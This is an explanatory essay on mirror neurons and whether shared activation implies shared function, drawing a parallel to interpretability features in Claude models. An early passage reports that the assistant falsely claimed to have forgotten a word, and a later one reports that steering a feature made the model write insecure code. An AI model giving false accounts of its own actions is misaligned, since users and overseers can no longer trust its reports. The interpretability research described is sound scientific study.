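# Mirror neurons and the inference from shared activation to shared function

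## Shared activation and what can be inferred from it

A mirror neuron is a neuron that fires both when an animal performs an action and when it observes a similar action by another. Neurophysiologists at the University of Parma discovered these cells in macaque monkeys in the early 1990s, in area F5 of the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements. Over the next two decades, researchers credited mirror neurons with a large share of social life, including language, empathy and understanding other people's actions. Much of the case for these claims rested on the observation that the same cells were active in both conditions. People who study the insides of large language models now similarly observe that some internal patterns, which researchers label with words such as "deception" or "fear", are active both when the model reads about other people and when it writes its own replies.

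Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues (1996) describe a typical cell in *Action recognition in the premotor cortex*. On each trial, an experimenter showed a monkey a raisin on a tray, and the neuron did not fire. It began to fire as the experimenter shaped his hand to take the raisin, and stopped once he had taken it. It did not fire while he moved the tray towards the monkey, but fired again when the monkey took the raisin. When the experimenter used pliers instead of his fingers, the neuron hardly responded.

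The language-model case comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) broke the model's internal activity into millions of features, which are directions in a network's activations that researchers treat as each standing for one concept. They labeled one feature "internal conflicts and dilemmas" because it was most active on texts about people who were torn, such as a man in "a terrible quandary". The researchers then asked the model to forget a word. A model of this type cannot do this, but the assistant (the character in whose voice a chat model answers) replied that it had. The dilemma feature was active just before that false reply.

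Both are cases of shared activation, meaning activity of the same neuron, brain area or feature in two conditions. The inference at issue is from shared activation to shared function, the stronger claim that the unit plays the same causal role in both conditions. Gallese and colleagues first used names like "grasping neurons" only as descriptions and called the names neutral as to function. In their discussion, however, they argued that if watching an action evokes the activity that represents this action when the monkey performs it, the monkey should recognise the action's meaning "because of the similarity between the two representations". In *Premotor cortex and the recognition of motor actions* (1996), the same four researchers more directly placed the motor representation "at the basis of the understanding of motor events". The parallel step for the dilemma feature would be to conclude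 that Claude was itself undecided when it wrote the false reply.

### Four claims

"The same unit is active in both" tends to stand in for several claims at once, and they need different evidence:

- The unit is active in both conditions.
- The unit carries the same information in both conditions.
- Acting depends on the unit, so that removing it disturbs the action.
- Perceiving depends on the unit, so that removing it disturbs the recognition of the action in others or, for a language model, the reading of a text about it.

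A neuron can be active both when a monkey acts and when it watches, yet carry different information in each case. One of the neurons that Gallese and colleagues recorded fired during the monkey's own grasps only if the monkey used a precision grip (thumb against index finger). When the monkey watched, the neuron fired for both a precision grip and a whole-hand grip. Its activity therefore indicated which of the two grips was being used only when the monkey itself was grasping.

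Recording can show when a unit is active and, with enough varied trials, what information its activity carries. Recording alone cannot show whether perceiving an action depends on the unit, because that concerns what would happen without it. The word "perceiving" is also imprecise. The literature uses "action understanding" for identifying a movement, its goal, or the intention behind it, and a unit might matter to one of these but not the others.

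### Three networks with one unit in common

A small example makes the gap between activity and dependence exact. Let d = 1 when a network acts and 0 otherwise, and let s = 1 when it sees another agent act and 0 otherwise. The network has two outputs. *Move* should equal d, and *recognise* should equal s. Every network contains the unit

h1 = d + s

which takes the value 1 during acting and 1 during seeing. It is a perfect mirror neuron, and for that very reason it cannot drive either output alone, since its value is the same in both conditions. Each network needs at least one more unit to tell them apart.

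Network A adds h2 = s and computes move = h1 − h2 = (d + s) − s = d and recognise = h2. Network B adds h3 = d and computes move = h3 and recognise = h1 − h3 = s. Network C has all three units and computes move = h1 − h2 and recognise = h1 − h3. All three networks give the right outputs. Suppose we now delete h1 by holding it at zero.

| Network | Move | Recognise | h1 when acting | h1 when seeing | Move when acting, h1 deleted | Recognise when seeing, h1 deleted |
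|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | h1 − h2 | h2 | 1 | 1 | 0 (fails) | 1 |
| B | h3 | h1 − h3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (fails) |
| C | h1 − h2 | h1 − h3 | 1 | 1 | 0 (fails) | 0 (fails) |

(The deletion also produces some values of −1, for instance in A's move output when the network sees an action. These count as no output.)

An experimenter with an electrode in h1 would get identical recordings from A, B and C. But only moving depends on h1 in A, only recognising depends on it in B, and both depend on it in C. In A, h1 also responds to the sight of an action, and the network has to subtract that response to avoid moving. One could also build a network with move = h3 and recognise = h2, in which h1 still responds in both conditions but neither output depends on it.

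Adding activity distinguishes the networks as well as deletion does. Suppose nobody is acting, so d = s = 0, and the experimenter forces h1 up to 1. Network A produces an unprompted movement, network B signals an action that isn't there, and network C does both.

Recording more units can let an experimenter tell acting from seeing. In A, the pair (h1, h2) is (1, 0) during acting and (1, 1) during seeing. This is a simple population code, a pattern of activity across many units that can differ between two conditions even when some of the same units are active in both. To learn which output uses h1, the experimenter would still need either the wiring or an intervention.

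Motor simulation is the proposal that we recognise another's action by running our own motor programme for it without moving. Network C satisfies all four claims but does not recognise actions this way. Its recognise output draws on h1 and h3 but not on the move output, so removing the move output would leave recognition intact. So although evidence that both abilities depend on one unit is stronger than evidence of shared activation, it does not establish the mechanism that many mirror-neuron theorists had in mind.

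### How much shared activation counts as evidence

None of this makes shared activation worthless. It can raise the probability of shared function, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. In its odds form the rule is:

odds of shared function after the finding = odds before × P(shared activation if function is shared) ÷ P(shared activation if it is not)

Shared activation can more than double the probability of shared function and still leave it less likely than not, as an example with invented figures shows. Before any recording, the odds of shared function are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Shared activation is 90% likely if the function is shared and 30% likely if it isn't, so observing it multiplies the odds by 3. The new odds are 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

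The result is very sensitive to the 30%. If it were 10%, the ratio would be 9 and the probability about 69%. If it were 90%, the recording would change nothing and the probability would stay at 20%. Disputes over mirror neurons are largely about this number, which represents how easily shared activation could arise for some other reason. In language models, an obvious candidate is the training data. Templeton and colleagues point out that training on varied text, including many stories of betrayal and flattery, should produce features for such things anyway, and the model has those same features available when it writes as the assistant.

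Searching raises the number further. On an average token (a word or piece of a word), fewer than 300 of the features in each of their dictionaries were active, but that is still a long list in which anyone examining the moment before a false reply can find a fitting label.

In 2006, Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* examined a closely related inference, which he called reverse inference. It concludes that a mental process is occurring because a brain area is active and earlier studies found that area active during the process. This is deductively valid only if the area is active only during that process. To measure how much support the inference gives when it falls short of proof, Poldrack took a region in Broca's area, which is traditionally considered a speech area and which Gallese and colleagues regarded as the human counterpart of F5. In a database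 of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the region was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and 199 of the 2,353 that did not (about 8%), a ratio of 2.3. Activation in the region would therefore raise a 50% probability that a task engaged language to 69%, which is weak evidence by the usual convention.

The ratio also depended on the size of the region, falling from 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide to 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. Poldrack warned that the database sorted mental processes into very coarse categories, so the exact values deserve little weight. But it makes sense that the ratio was lower for the larger region, because a larger region can be active for more unrelated reasons.

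### Recording and intervening

In single-cell recording, a researcher lowers a fine metal electrode into the brain until it picks up the electrical impulses of one neuron. Gallese and colleagues recorded 532 cells in F5 this way and classed 92 as mirror neurons. The method shows precisely which cell fired and when. Because it is invasive, most work on people uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of local brain activity. Each point in an fMRI image covers a great many neurons, so an area can show activity during both acting and watching even if different cells respond in each case.

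Magnetic stimulation of the brain uses a coil against the scalp to send a brief pulse into the cortex below. In some experiments, the pulse makes a muscle twitch, and a larger twitch means that the motor system was readier to move that muscle. In a 1995 experiment that Gallese and colleagues summarise, the response in people's hand and arm muscles grew while they watched someone grasp an object. Although this experiment involved stimulating the brain, it was still a measurement of shared activation. Other experiments use pulses to disrupt an area briefly and check whether recognition suffers, which tests whether recognition depends on that area. Lesion studies test the same thing in people who have lost brain tissue, often through a stroke. They are informative but crude, because damage seldom stays within the borders of one area.

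A language model is far easier to get at. Its activations are the numbers that its units take on as it processes each token, and a researcher can read or overwrite any of them. Single units usually respond to a jumble of unrelated things, which is why researchers look for features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as a weighted sum:

activations ≈ constant + f1 × direction 1 + f2 × direction 2 + …

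Here each f is the strength of one feature and can't go below zero. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token. A person or another model then labels each feature, usually from the texts that activate it most. The label therefore summarises the text the model was processing, and may not fit what the feature does when the model acts.

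The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest became two in the next and eleven in the largest. In principle, a feature that seems to serve both reading and acting could split into separate features for each in a bigger dictionary, much as one fMRI signal can combine the activity of separate groups of cells.

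Researchers who already know which property they are looking for, such as dishonesty, can use a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect that property from a model's activations. In toy networks A, B and C, a probe on h1 would detect "someone is acting" without error. *What Decoding Can’t Do* (Weiskopf, 2021) points out more generally that classifiers in brain imaging have no built-in causal direction and can predict causes from effects as well as effects from causes.

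A probe can also succeed using only simple word statistics. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tried the same kind of decoding with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that reflect which words occur near each other. Averaging these vectors was enough to decode the emotion, even in stories that never named it. This result does not affect the separate finding that the directions influence what Claude writes.

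Researchers use steering and ablation to test whether a feature influences what a model does. Steering adds to a feature, or clamps it at a chosen value, while the model runs. Ablation removes a feature to see what stops working. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on many kinds of errors in computer code, and noted that this showed only that it responded to bugs. When they clamped it to three times its maximum on correct code, the model produced an error message for a fault that did not exist. When they clamped it far below zero on faulty code, the model gave the output that correct code would have produced. The feature evidently affects whether the model reports an error, which is different from taking part when the model makes one. A neighbouring feature for unsafe code comes closer to that second role. When it was clamped to five times its maximum, the model wrote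 a program with a security flaw that it otherwise avoided.

Values like these lie well outside the normal range, so they show what a feature can cause but not what it does at ordinary strength. Ablation, or removing the feature, is the better test of that, and its results can differ sharply from a ranking by activity. Templeton and colleagues had the model finish a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Of the ten most active features, only three were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer, "Sacramento". A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, ranked 70th by activity but was among the five whose removal had the largest effect. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, but one such case is enough to show that the most active features are not always the most causally important.

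The researchers also steered the dilemma feature, clamping it to twice its maximum activation just before the reply. The assistant then gave the "forgotten" word and explained that it could not really forget. Strengthening the feature therefore made the answer honest, although the feature had also been active, at its natural strength, before the false answer. Ablating it at that same point in the text would test whether its natural activity made the false answer more likely, made it less likely or had no effect.

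## Grasping neurons in monkeys and the claim that they understand actions

The Parma group discovered mirror neurons by accident. In the summer of 1991 they were recording from F5 cells that fired when a monkey noticed an object or picked it up. According to Nautilus' *A Closer Look at the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024), Vittorio Gallese picked up some of the objects to show them to a monkey before the experiment formally began, and cells that had fired during the monkey's own grasps fired again. Di Pellegrino, Fadiga and colleagues published the finding in *Understanding motor events* (1992). The title already named a function, understanding, although the evidence consisted of recordings.

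### What the Parma group recorded

The fuller study that Gallese and colleagues published in 1996 used two macaques. Each monkey sat in a chair and took food and other objects of various sizes, which called for different grips. An experimenter in front of it then grasped food, put it down, handed it to a colleague, waved his arms and made threatening gestures. Mirror neurons made up 17% of the sample (92 neurons). They did not respond to food alone, faces or arm-waving, and they responded little or not at all when a hand mimed a grasp without an object.

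To test whether cells that fired when a monkey grasped a raisin were responding to the sight of its own hand, the researchers recorded from 14 of them while the monkeys grasped in the dark. All 14 still fired. The researchers also checked whether the monkeys were making small, unnoticed movements while they watched. Electrodes over the hand and mouth muscles picked up no muscle activity, and none of 49 cells in the primary motor cortex, which controls movement more directly than F5 does, fired while the monkey watched.

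The motor cortex result has not held up. *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons* (Kilner and Lemon, 2013) reviews 25 monkey studies, including one that found mirror responses in 77 of 132 motor cortex cells with outputs towards the spinal cord. But recordings from up to 11 muscles in that study showed no activity during watching, so the original conclusion that the monkeys weren't moving still looks right.

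Gallese and colleagues sorted the 92 cells by how closely the observed action that triggered a cell matched the performed one:

- Strictly congruent cells (29, or 31.5%) matched both in the action and in its manner, for example a grasp with a precision grip.
- Broadly congruent cells (56, or 60.9%) showed a link but not an identity. Most of these fired for one action when the monkey performed it and for two or more when it watched.
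- Non-congruent cells (7, or 7.6%) showed no clear relationship.

Only three of the broadly congruent cells seemed to respond to the goal of an observed action regardless of how the experimenter achieved it. They fired whether he grasped the food with his hand or his mouth.

Together, the congruent cells make up 92% of the sample, but many of these matches could be due to chance, because grasping dominated both the observed and the performed actions. According to the published tables, 69 of the 92 cells responded to the sight of a hand grasping something, and 71 fired when the monkey grasped by hand. If these two properties were independent, one would expect about 53 cells (69 × 71 ÷ 92) to have both. Strict congruence is harder to attribute to chance, since the match extends to the manner of the action. Even so, the researchers scored each response only as present or absent, and two actions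 can both raise a cell's firing above its resting level, but by very different amounts.

The measured share of mirror neurons in F5 also depends on how researchers choose their cells. Across 11 studies it averaged 33.6% and ranged from 9.8% to 49.8%. Kilner and Lemon noticed that the figure rose over the years. They attributed the rise to sampling, because later teams tended to select cells with the right motor properties before testing whether those cells responded when the monkey watched an action.

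### Hidden grasps, sounds and intentions

If a mirror neuron responded only to the sight of a hand closing on an object, there would be little reason to say that it understands the action. The Parma group therefore looked for neurons that kept responding when what the monkey saw changed or disappeared but the goal of the action stayed the same.

In *I Know What You Are Doing*, Umiltà, Kohler and colleagues (2001) hid the crucial part of a grasp from the monkey. The experimenter stood behind a metal frame and reached for an object. In some trials an opaque screen covered half of the frame, so the monkey saw the hand set off but not take hold of the object. In others the experimenter made the same movement with no object there, again with and without the screen. With the screen in place, the monkey saw the same movement in both cases, and only its knowledge of whether an object was there differed.

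Of 37 mirror neurons tested in all conditions, 19 responded to the hidden grasp. Seven responded as strongly as they did in full view, and nine more weakly. The main example cells fired for the hidden grasp but hardly at all for the hidden mime, so the approaching arm alone did not drive them. The other 18 cells responded only when the hand's contact with the object was visible, and a theory of what mirror neurons do has to account for them too.

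*Hearing Sounds, Understanding Actions* (Kohler, Keysers and colleagues, 2002) described F5 cells that fired both when a monkey performed an action and when it heard the sound the action makes. Most also fired when the monkey saw the action. The researchers concluded that the cells code "the meaning of actions". A further analysis, *Audiovisual mirror neurons and action recognition* (Keysers, Kohler and colleagues, 2003), found that in half of the cells, responses to sound and sight did not differ significantly in strength. Only a minority of F5 neurons had auditory responses, 12.7% and 21.3% in the two studies that Kilner and Lemon reviewed.

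This rules out the idea that the cells only detect a visual pattern. But a monkey that tears paper also sees and hears itself doing it, so the motor, visual and auditory signals repeatedly occur together. A cell could come to respond to all of them through ordinary learning, whether or not it contributes to recognition.

In *Parietal lobe*, Fogassi, Ferrari and colleagues (2005) studied intentions by recording from the inferior parietal lobule, which lies further back in the brain than F5 and is connected to it. A monkey watched an experimenter grasp an object and then either bring it to his mouth or put it in a container. Many cells fired differently during the grasp depending on what came next, although the next act had not yet begun. Averaging over two studies of this kind, Kilner and Lemon report that 53% of the mirror neurons fired more for grasping to eat, 17% fired more for grasping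 to place, and 30% showed no difference. The abstract of *Parietal lobe* ends with the claim that these neurons "allow the observer to understand the agent's intentions".

The recordings show that the cells carry information about more than the shape of a moving hand, including, in the parietal lobe, what the hand will do next. But "allow" implies causation, and nobody had interfered with the cells. In the hidden-grasp experiment the monkey received a reward after every trial, so it never had to show that it had recognised anything.

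Some later results also fit poorly with a pure goal code. In one experiment, 149 of 201 mirror neurons responded more strongly to some views of an action than to others, and 60 of them favoured a single view, even though the goal of a grasp is the same from the side as from the front. These cells could still contribute to a goal code if other cells combined their outputs, but then those other cells would do the generalising across views.

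### Understanding "from the inside"

Giacomo Rizzolatti, who led the Parma group, and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia gave the theory its best-known formulation in 2010, when they wrote of understanding an action "from the inside". In its strongest form, the argument that they and Gallese developed goes roughly like this:

1. Motor cells in F5 represent goals such as grasping. Most of them do not fire for elementary movements, and some fire whether the monkey grasps with its hand or its mouth.
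2. An animal that acts can predict what its action will bring about, because it has learned to connect its motor representations with their results.
3. Watching or hearing another's action activates the same motor representation, even when part of the action is out of sight.
4. The observer can therefore apply what it knows about its own actions to the other's action, and so understand what the other is doing.

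The argument does not make mirror neurons necessary for every kind of action understanding. A purely visual system could learn to tell grasping from pushing, and to expect food to disappear after a grasp. *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails in macaque ventral premotor* (Pomper, Shams and colleagues, 2023) summarises the position as holding that the motor representation is a prerequisite for a special kind of understanding that sensory processing alone cannot provide. Limiting the claim in this way makes the theory more plausible, but it also means that a monkey that lost its mirror neurons and still recognised actions perfectly well would not refute it.

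Cook, Bird and colleagues object in *Mirror neurons* that terms such as "real understanding" and "understanding from within" have no operational definition. Nobody has specified what an animal with this understanding would do differently from one that recognised actions in some other way. The 1996 claim was easier to test, because Gallese and colleagues used "understanding" to mean that the monkey recognises an action, tells it apart from similar ones and responds appropriately.

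In either version, the weak point is the inference from step 3 to step 4. Step 3 is a claim about activation, while step 4 also requires that a later stage of processing in the brain uses that activation to recognise the action. The recordings don't show whether this happens.

### Where the goal might come from

Gallese and colleagues knew of cells with very similar visual responses in the superior temporal sulcus, a region of the temporal lobe that processes vision. These cells respond to the same hand actions as mirror neurons and don't respond when someone mimes those actions. Unlike mirror neurons, they don't fire when the monkey moves. In their 1996 paper, Gallese and colleagues considered two explanations. The temporal cells might send a description of the action to F5, which matches it to a motor programme. Or the temporal region might represent what the action means, while F5 represents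 it for the practical purposes of acting. They added that both could be true. If only the second is true, a monkey could recognise a grasp without F5.

In 2007 the psychologist Gergely Csibra proposed that parts of the brain outside the motor system work out the goal of an action from the movement, the object and the setting. On his account, the motor system then reconstructs how one would reach that goal, which helps the observer predict what the other will do next. On the Parma account, by contrast, the motor system matches the observed movement, and the match gives the observer the goal.

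The experiments on goals fit this account at least as well as they fit the original one. When the screen hid the grasp, the monkey could not see the hand on the object, so it had no sight of the grasp to match. Some process had to combine the sight of the reaching arm with the knowledge that an object was there. Similarly, parietal cells could distinguish grasping to eat from grasping to place only if some cue, such as the kind of object or the presence of a container, had already indicated which was coming.

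Umiltà and colleagues could reply with their suggestion that partial information can trigger the whole motor representation. Seeing the start of a reach and remembering the object might be enough to activate the grasping programme, which then fills in the rest. On this view, the motor system still recognises the action. The remaining dispute is whether the brain has already identified the action before F5 becomes active, which can't be determined by recording from F5 alone.

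The defenders have since moved some way towards Csibra's position. In the 2022 review *Mirror neurons 30 years later*, Bonini, Rotunno, Gallese and colleagues grant that mirroring does not seem reducible to the one-to-one matching that the group first proposed. They note that, apart from one parietal area, the parietal and frontal areas with mirror neurons have almost no direct connections with the visual areas of the superior temporal sulcus. Their scheme includes predictive signals that reach the premotor cortex from further forward in the brain.

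### Choosing what to do next

In a 2009 critique, Gregory Hickok, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, suggested instead that mirror neurons help the monkey select its own actions. A monkey that sees an experimenter take a raisin might want it too, and seeing the action could prompt the monkey's motor system as seeing an object does. F5 also contains canonical neurons, which fire both when a monkey sees an object and when it performs the action that usually goes with that object. These neurons presumably help the monkey choose a grip, and few people would say that they are how it understands what the object is.

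Some cells fit this reading very well. Cook and colleagues describe "logically related" mirror neurons, which fire, for instance, both when an experimenter places food in front of the monkey and when the monkey grasps it. The two actions differ, but the first gives the monkey a good reason to perform the second. Distance and reward also affect many ordinary mirror neurons. In one experiment, 28 of 105 cells responded more to actions within the monkey's reach and 27 responded more to actions beyond it. In another, 40 of 87 cells responded more when the experimenter grasped an object that brought a reward, and 11 showed the opposite pattern. Distance and reward matter a lot to what the monkey might do in response, even when the experimenter's action is the same. However, they also affect how interesting the scene is, so attention could explain part of the result. In addition, 50 of the 105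 cells had no preference for distance.

The Parma group had addressed a narrower version of the idea in 1996. They considered whether a monkey that watches a grasp is preparing to make the same grasp as quickly as possible, and gave two reasons against it. The monkey does not perform the action during or just after watching, and the cells stop firing while the experimenter moves the food towards the monkey, when preparation should continue.

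These are good arguments against the idea that the monkey is preparing to copy what it sees. They are weaker against Hickok, because an animal can register an option, perhaps only briefly, without taking it. Strict congruence is harder to explain on his reading. If the cells link what others do to whatever the monkey should do about it, it isn't obvious why the observed and performed actions should so often match down to the grip. The most promising explanation is that monkeys constantly see their own hands while grasping, and so learn to associate each grip with its appearance. This would explain the match without assuming that it serves a purpose.

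By 2022 the two sides had moved closer on this question too. Bonini and colleagues proposed a "social affordance" hypothesis, in which cells that respond to others' actions help an animal choose and plan its own behaviour towards those others. The hypothesis still gives these cells a central role in social life, but much of that role is in responding to others.

### The experiment that is missing

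The three accounts make different predictions about what would happen if researchers silenced the mirror neurons in F5:

| Account | Telling apart actions it has seen | Predicting how an unfinished action continues | Choosing a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parma, 1996 | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Csibra | Unaffected | Worse | Worse where it relies on prediction |
| Hickok | Unaffected | Unaffected | Worse |

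No published experiment appears to have done this and then tested whether the monkey still recognised actions. Pomper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was too little evidence for or against the claim about understanding, and that a critical test would have to manipulate these cells and measure the effects.

The causal experiments that Bonini and colleagues cite concern other parts of the brain. When researchers injected a drug to inhibit the anterior cingulate cortex of rats, the animals froze less when they saw another rat receive a shock. Monkeys with damage to the same region showed less preference for outcomes that rewarded a partner. When researchers temporarily inactivated the lateral hypothalamus of a monkey observing another, rewards to the other monkey no longer affected the observer's motivation. These experiments show that brain regions with cells that respond to others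 can matter for social behaviour, but they do not test whether a monkey can tell a grasp from a push.

A direct test looks feasible, if laborious. One could train a monkey to report with an eye movement which of two hand actions it had just seen, and then inactivate F5 with a drug. The monkey would respond with its eyes because inactivating F5 may impair hand movements, and a clumsy hand response could be mistaken for a failure of recognition. It would also need a comparison task of equal difficulty, such as telling apart two movements of a mechanical object, to show that any loss was specific to actions. Because the drug would silence every cell in the area, a loss of recognition would implicate F5 but not its mirror neurons specifically. Preserved recognition would be easier to interpret and would count heavily against the 1996 claim, though defenders of "understanding from the inside"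 could reply that the monkey had lost something the task did not measure.

### The same cells, mostly a different code

An easier question to answer is whether mirror neurons represent an observed action the same way as a performed one. If they don't, step 3 of the argument fails and there is less need to test step 4.

Pomper and colleagues trained two monkeys on a task with three identical-looking objects on a rotating table. Each object could move in only one way, so the monkey had to lift it, twist it or shift it to the right, and the colour of a light indicated which. In a separate block of trials, the monkey watched a person perform the same actions. The researchers recorded 240 cells in F5, and 177 of them met the criteria for mirror neurons. They divided each trial into 24 intervals and checked whether the relation between firing and type of action was the same in both blocks.

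The cells mostly did not code actions the same way when the monkey acted and when it watched. A cell might fire most for a shift when the monkey was acting and most for a lift when it was watching. The relation could also change within a trial. One cell fired most for lifting in both conditions while the object was being manipulated, but when the monkey watched, the cell came to fire most for twisting once the person was holding the object in place. About 20% of the cells had periods with a shared code. These periods were too common and too closely grouped to be chance, but they did not cover the whole action.

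The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish lifting, twisting and shifting using the cells' population activity during the monkey's own actions, and applied it to their activity during watching. If the two codes were the same, this classifier should do about as well as one trained on watching. It did better than chance, so the population activity in the two conditions has something in common, but classifiers trained on watching did much better. Pomper and colleagues conclude that F5 as a whole does not represent an observed action as if the observer were performing it. At best, small groups of cells do so during parts of an action, and another area would have to read their activity at the right moments.

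This is strong evidence against literal mirroring across the population, and it comes from the area where the theory began. But the test only concerned differences between three actions. A cell that fired equally for all three would contribute nothing to the classifier, yet it could still signal in both conditions that someone was handling the object. Whether the codes agree may therefore depend on what researchers try to decode. Mazurek, Rouse and Schieber reported in 2018 that models fitted to mirror neuron activity during a monkey's own actions could also follow the stages of a trial, such as waiting and moving, while the monkey watched. Albertini and colleagues in Parma found in 2021 that premotor cells used largely the same code for an observed hand and an observed moving object, but a different one for the monkey's own actions.

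In one sample of F5 cells with outputs to the spinal cord, 14 of the 31 mirror neurons fired more than at rest while the monkey watched an action, and 17 fired less. Bonini and colleagues suggest that some of this activity helps to prevent unwanted movement. They cite evidence that activity in the primary motor cortex during watching is more like activity on trials in which a monkey has to hold still than like activity during movement. They also say that the match between visual and motor selectivity appears mainly in populations of cells and less in single cells, which abandons the simple picture in which one cell represents one action, whoever performs it.

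Pomper and colleagues propose instead that mirror neurons represent the pursuit of a goal from the observer's own viewpoint. They leave open whether the goal remains the other individual's or has become the observer's own. If it has become the observer's own, a monkey that watches someone lift an object is in some sense also pursuing the goal of lifting it, and can step in or learn from the action. This version is fairly close to Hickok's idea.

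### How the claim spread, and what is left of the field

In 2000, well before most of these tests, the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran predicted that mirror neurons "will do for psychology what DNA did for biology". Researchers quickly proposed more functions for them. Cook and colleagues found published proposals linking mirror neurons to imitation, empathy, language, music, sexual orientation and the experience of art, and linking their malfunction to autism, schizophrenia, cigarette addiction and obesity.

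Very little of this literature involved recordings from mirror neurons. Kilner and Lemon's 2013 search returned more than 800 papers, while only 25 papers had reported quantitative recordings from macaques. Bonini and colleagues later examined 1,678 articles that cited the five most-cited monkey papers. Only 8% studied animals, while 60% studied people and 32% were theoretical. Most of the human studies used indirect methods, so they relied on the existing interpretation of the monkey cells and could not check it.

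The decline was also fast. By Nautilus' count, scientists published more than 300 papers with "mirror neuron" in the title in 2013 and fewer than 150 in 2020. Gallese says that researchers censor themselves, avoiding the term because they fear journals will reject their papers. Some now write of an "action activation network" instead. Such avoidance would make the number of titles fall more than the amount of research, though it is hard to say by how much. Hickok attributes the decline to a definition that had stretched until the theory became untestable.

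The definition of a mirror neuron has loosened. The original criteria excluded cells that responded to objects alone or to actions with tools, and Bonini and colleagues acknowledge that recent large-scale recordings would have yielded far fewer mirror neurons under those criteria. They regard the change as progress because it showed how widely the brain maps information about others onto areas that deal with the self. But under looser criteria, shared activation is also easier to find where there is no shared function, so it is weaker evidence that the function is shared.

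Much of the current revival concerns other species and other kinds of behaviour. In 2023 a team at Stanford University reported cells in mice that fire both when a mouse attacks and when it watches other mice fight. Hickok says these cells are not mirror neurons by the original definition, because they are not motor cells. Emily Wu, a neurologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, is less concerned about the name and would rather catalogue cells with mirror properties wherever they occur.

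## Tests in people of whether recognising an action needs the motor system

Recognition is much easier to test in people than in monkeys, because people can say what they have just seen. Some people have lost part of their motor system to a stroke or a degenerative disease, and a few were born without the limbs that they watch others use. If we recognise actions by running our own motor programmes, these people should have trouble recognising them. The cells involved are harder to identify in people, because researchers can rarely record from single neurons in a human brain.

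### Do people have mirror neurons?

In 2010 Roy Mukamel and colleagues reported cells in patients with epilepsy that responded both when the patient performed an action and when the patient watched someone else perform it. Doctors had chosen where to implant the electrodes in order to find the source of the patients' seizures, and none recorded from the human counterpart of F5. A year later, *Modulation of Brain Activity during Action Observation* still described mirror neurons in the human counterparts of the monkey areas as unconfirmed.

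Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions*, recorded from two people with paralysis in all four limbs. Both had electrodes in the hand area of the motor cortex and in the superior parietal lobule, which lies further back and helps link vision to movement. The participants either intended to lift, slide or rotate something, or watched a video of the same action. Few motor cortex units responded in both conditions: 7 of 421 in one participant, and 18 of 441 and 16 of 479 at two sites in the other. A larger share of parietal units did, 76 of 326 and 61 of 532. At their best, classifiers using parietal activity identified which of the three actions a participant was watching about 77% of the time, against 33% by chance.

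Most of these units combined the impulses of several neurons, so some of the overlap could come from neighbouring cells that each responded in only one condition. In a further experiment, one participant had to intend one action while watching another. The parietal area carried information about the observed action only when that action mattered to the task, while activity in the motor cortex reflected the intended action throughout. If the parietal area automatically recognised every action a person saw, its activity should not have depended on the task. However, the participant may have paid less attention to videos that didn't matter.

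Most other human evidence comes from fMRI, which shows that premotor and parietal areas are active during both acting and watching, though the neurons involved may differ. If a voxel, the smallest element of an fMRI image, held only 100 neurons, it would look equally active in both conditions whether the same 50 fired each time or 50 fired only during acting and the other 50 only during watching.

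Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart using adaptation, the tendency of neurons to respond less to something repeated. A person grasps an object and then watches a grasp. If the same neurons respond to both, the signal during watching should be weaker than after a different action. If separate groups respond, performing the grasp first should not weaken the signal.

The results conflict. De la Rosa, Schillinger and colleagues (2016), in *fMRI Adaptation between Action Observation and Action Execution*, reported such adaptation in the human counterpart of F5. They pointed out that earlier studies with positive results had looked only in areas chosen in advance, while those with negative results had used actions without objects. The absence of objects could matter a good deal. In *Dissociating Object Directed and Non-Object Directed Action in the Human Mirror System*, a 2012 fMRI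 study, acting and watching activated some of the same premotor and parietal areas only when the actions involved objects.

Sharma and Nelissen (2023), in *No Evidence for Cross-Modal fMRI Adaptation in Macaque Parieto-Premotor Mirror Neuron Regions*, tested the method in areas known to contain mirror neurons. Two macaques grasped an object or touched a surface eight times in the dark, then watched a person do the same action or the other one. These areas showed no adaptation. The method can therefore miss mirror neurons where they exist, so a negative result in people is little evidence against human mirror neurons.

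It would be surprising if people had no mirror neurons, given the monkey recordings and the cells that Mukamel and colleagues found. But no test of recognition so far has disrupted mirror neurons specifically. Researchers have instead tested people with damage to whole motor areas, disrupted those areas with magnetic pulses, or studied people who lack the motor programmes they would need to simulate the action.

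### Three things that "understanding" can mean

Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2019), in *Conceptualizing and testing action understanding*, separated three abilities that researchers had called action understanding. A person opening a jar can illustrate them:

- Action identification means using the configuration of the body parts to tell which action it is. The observer sees that the hand is twisting and not pushing.
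- Goal identification means recognising the immediate goal across different actions. The observer sees that the person is opening something, and would also see this if the person tore open a packet.
- Intention identification means working out the hidden mental state behind the action, such as a wish to make breakfast for a guest.

Thompson and colleagues concluded that there was some evidence that mirror neurons contribute to identifying actions, but little that they contribute to identifying goals or intentions.

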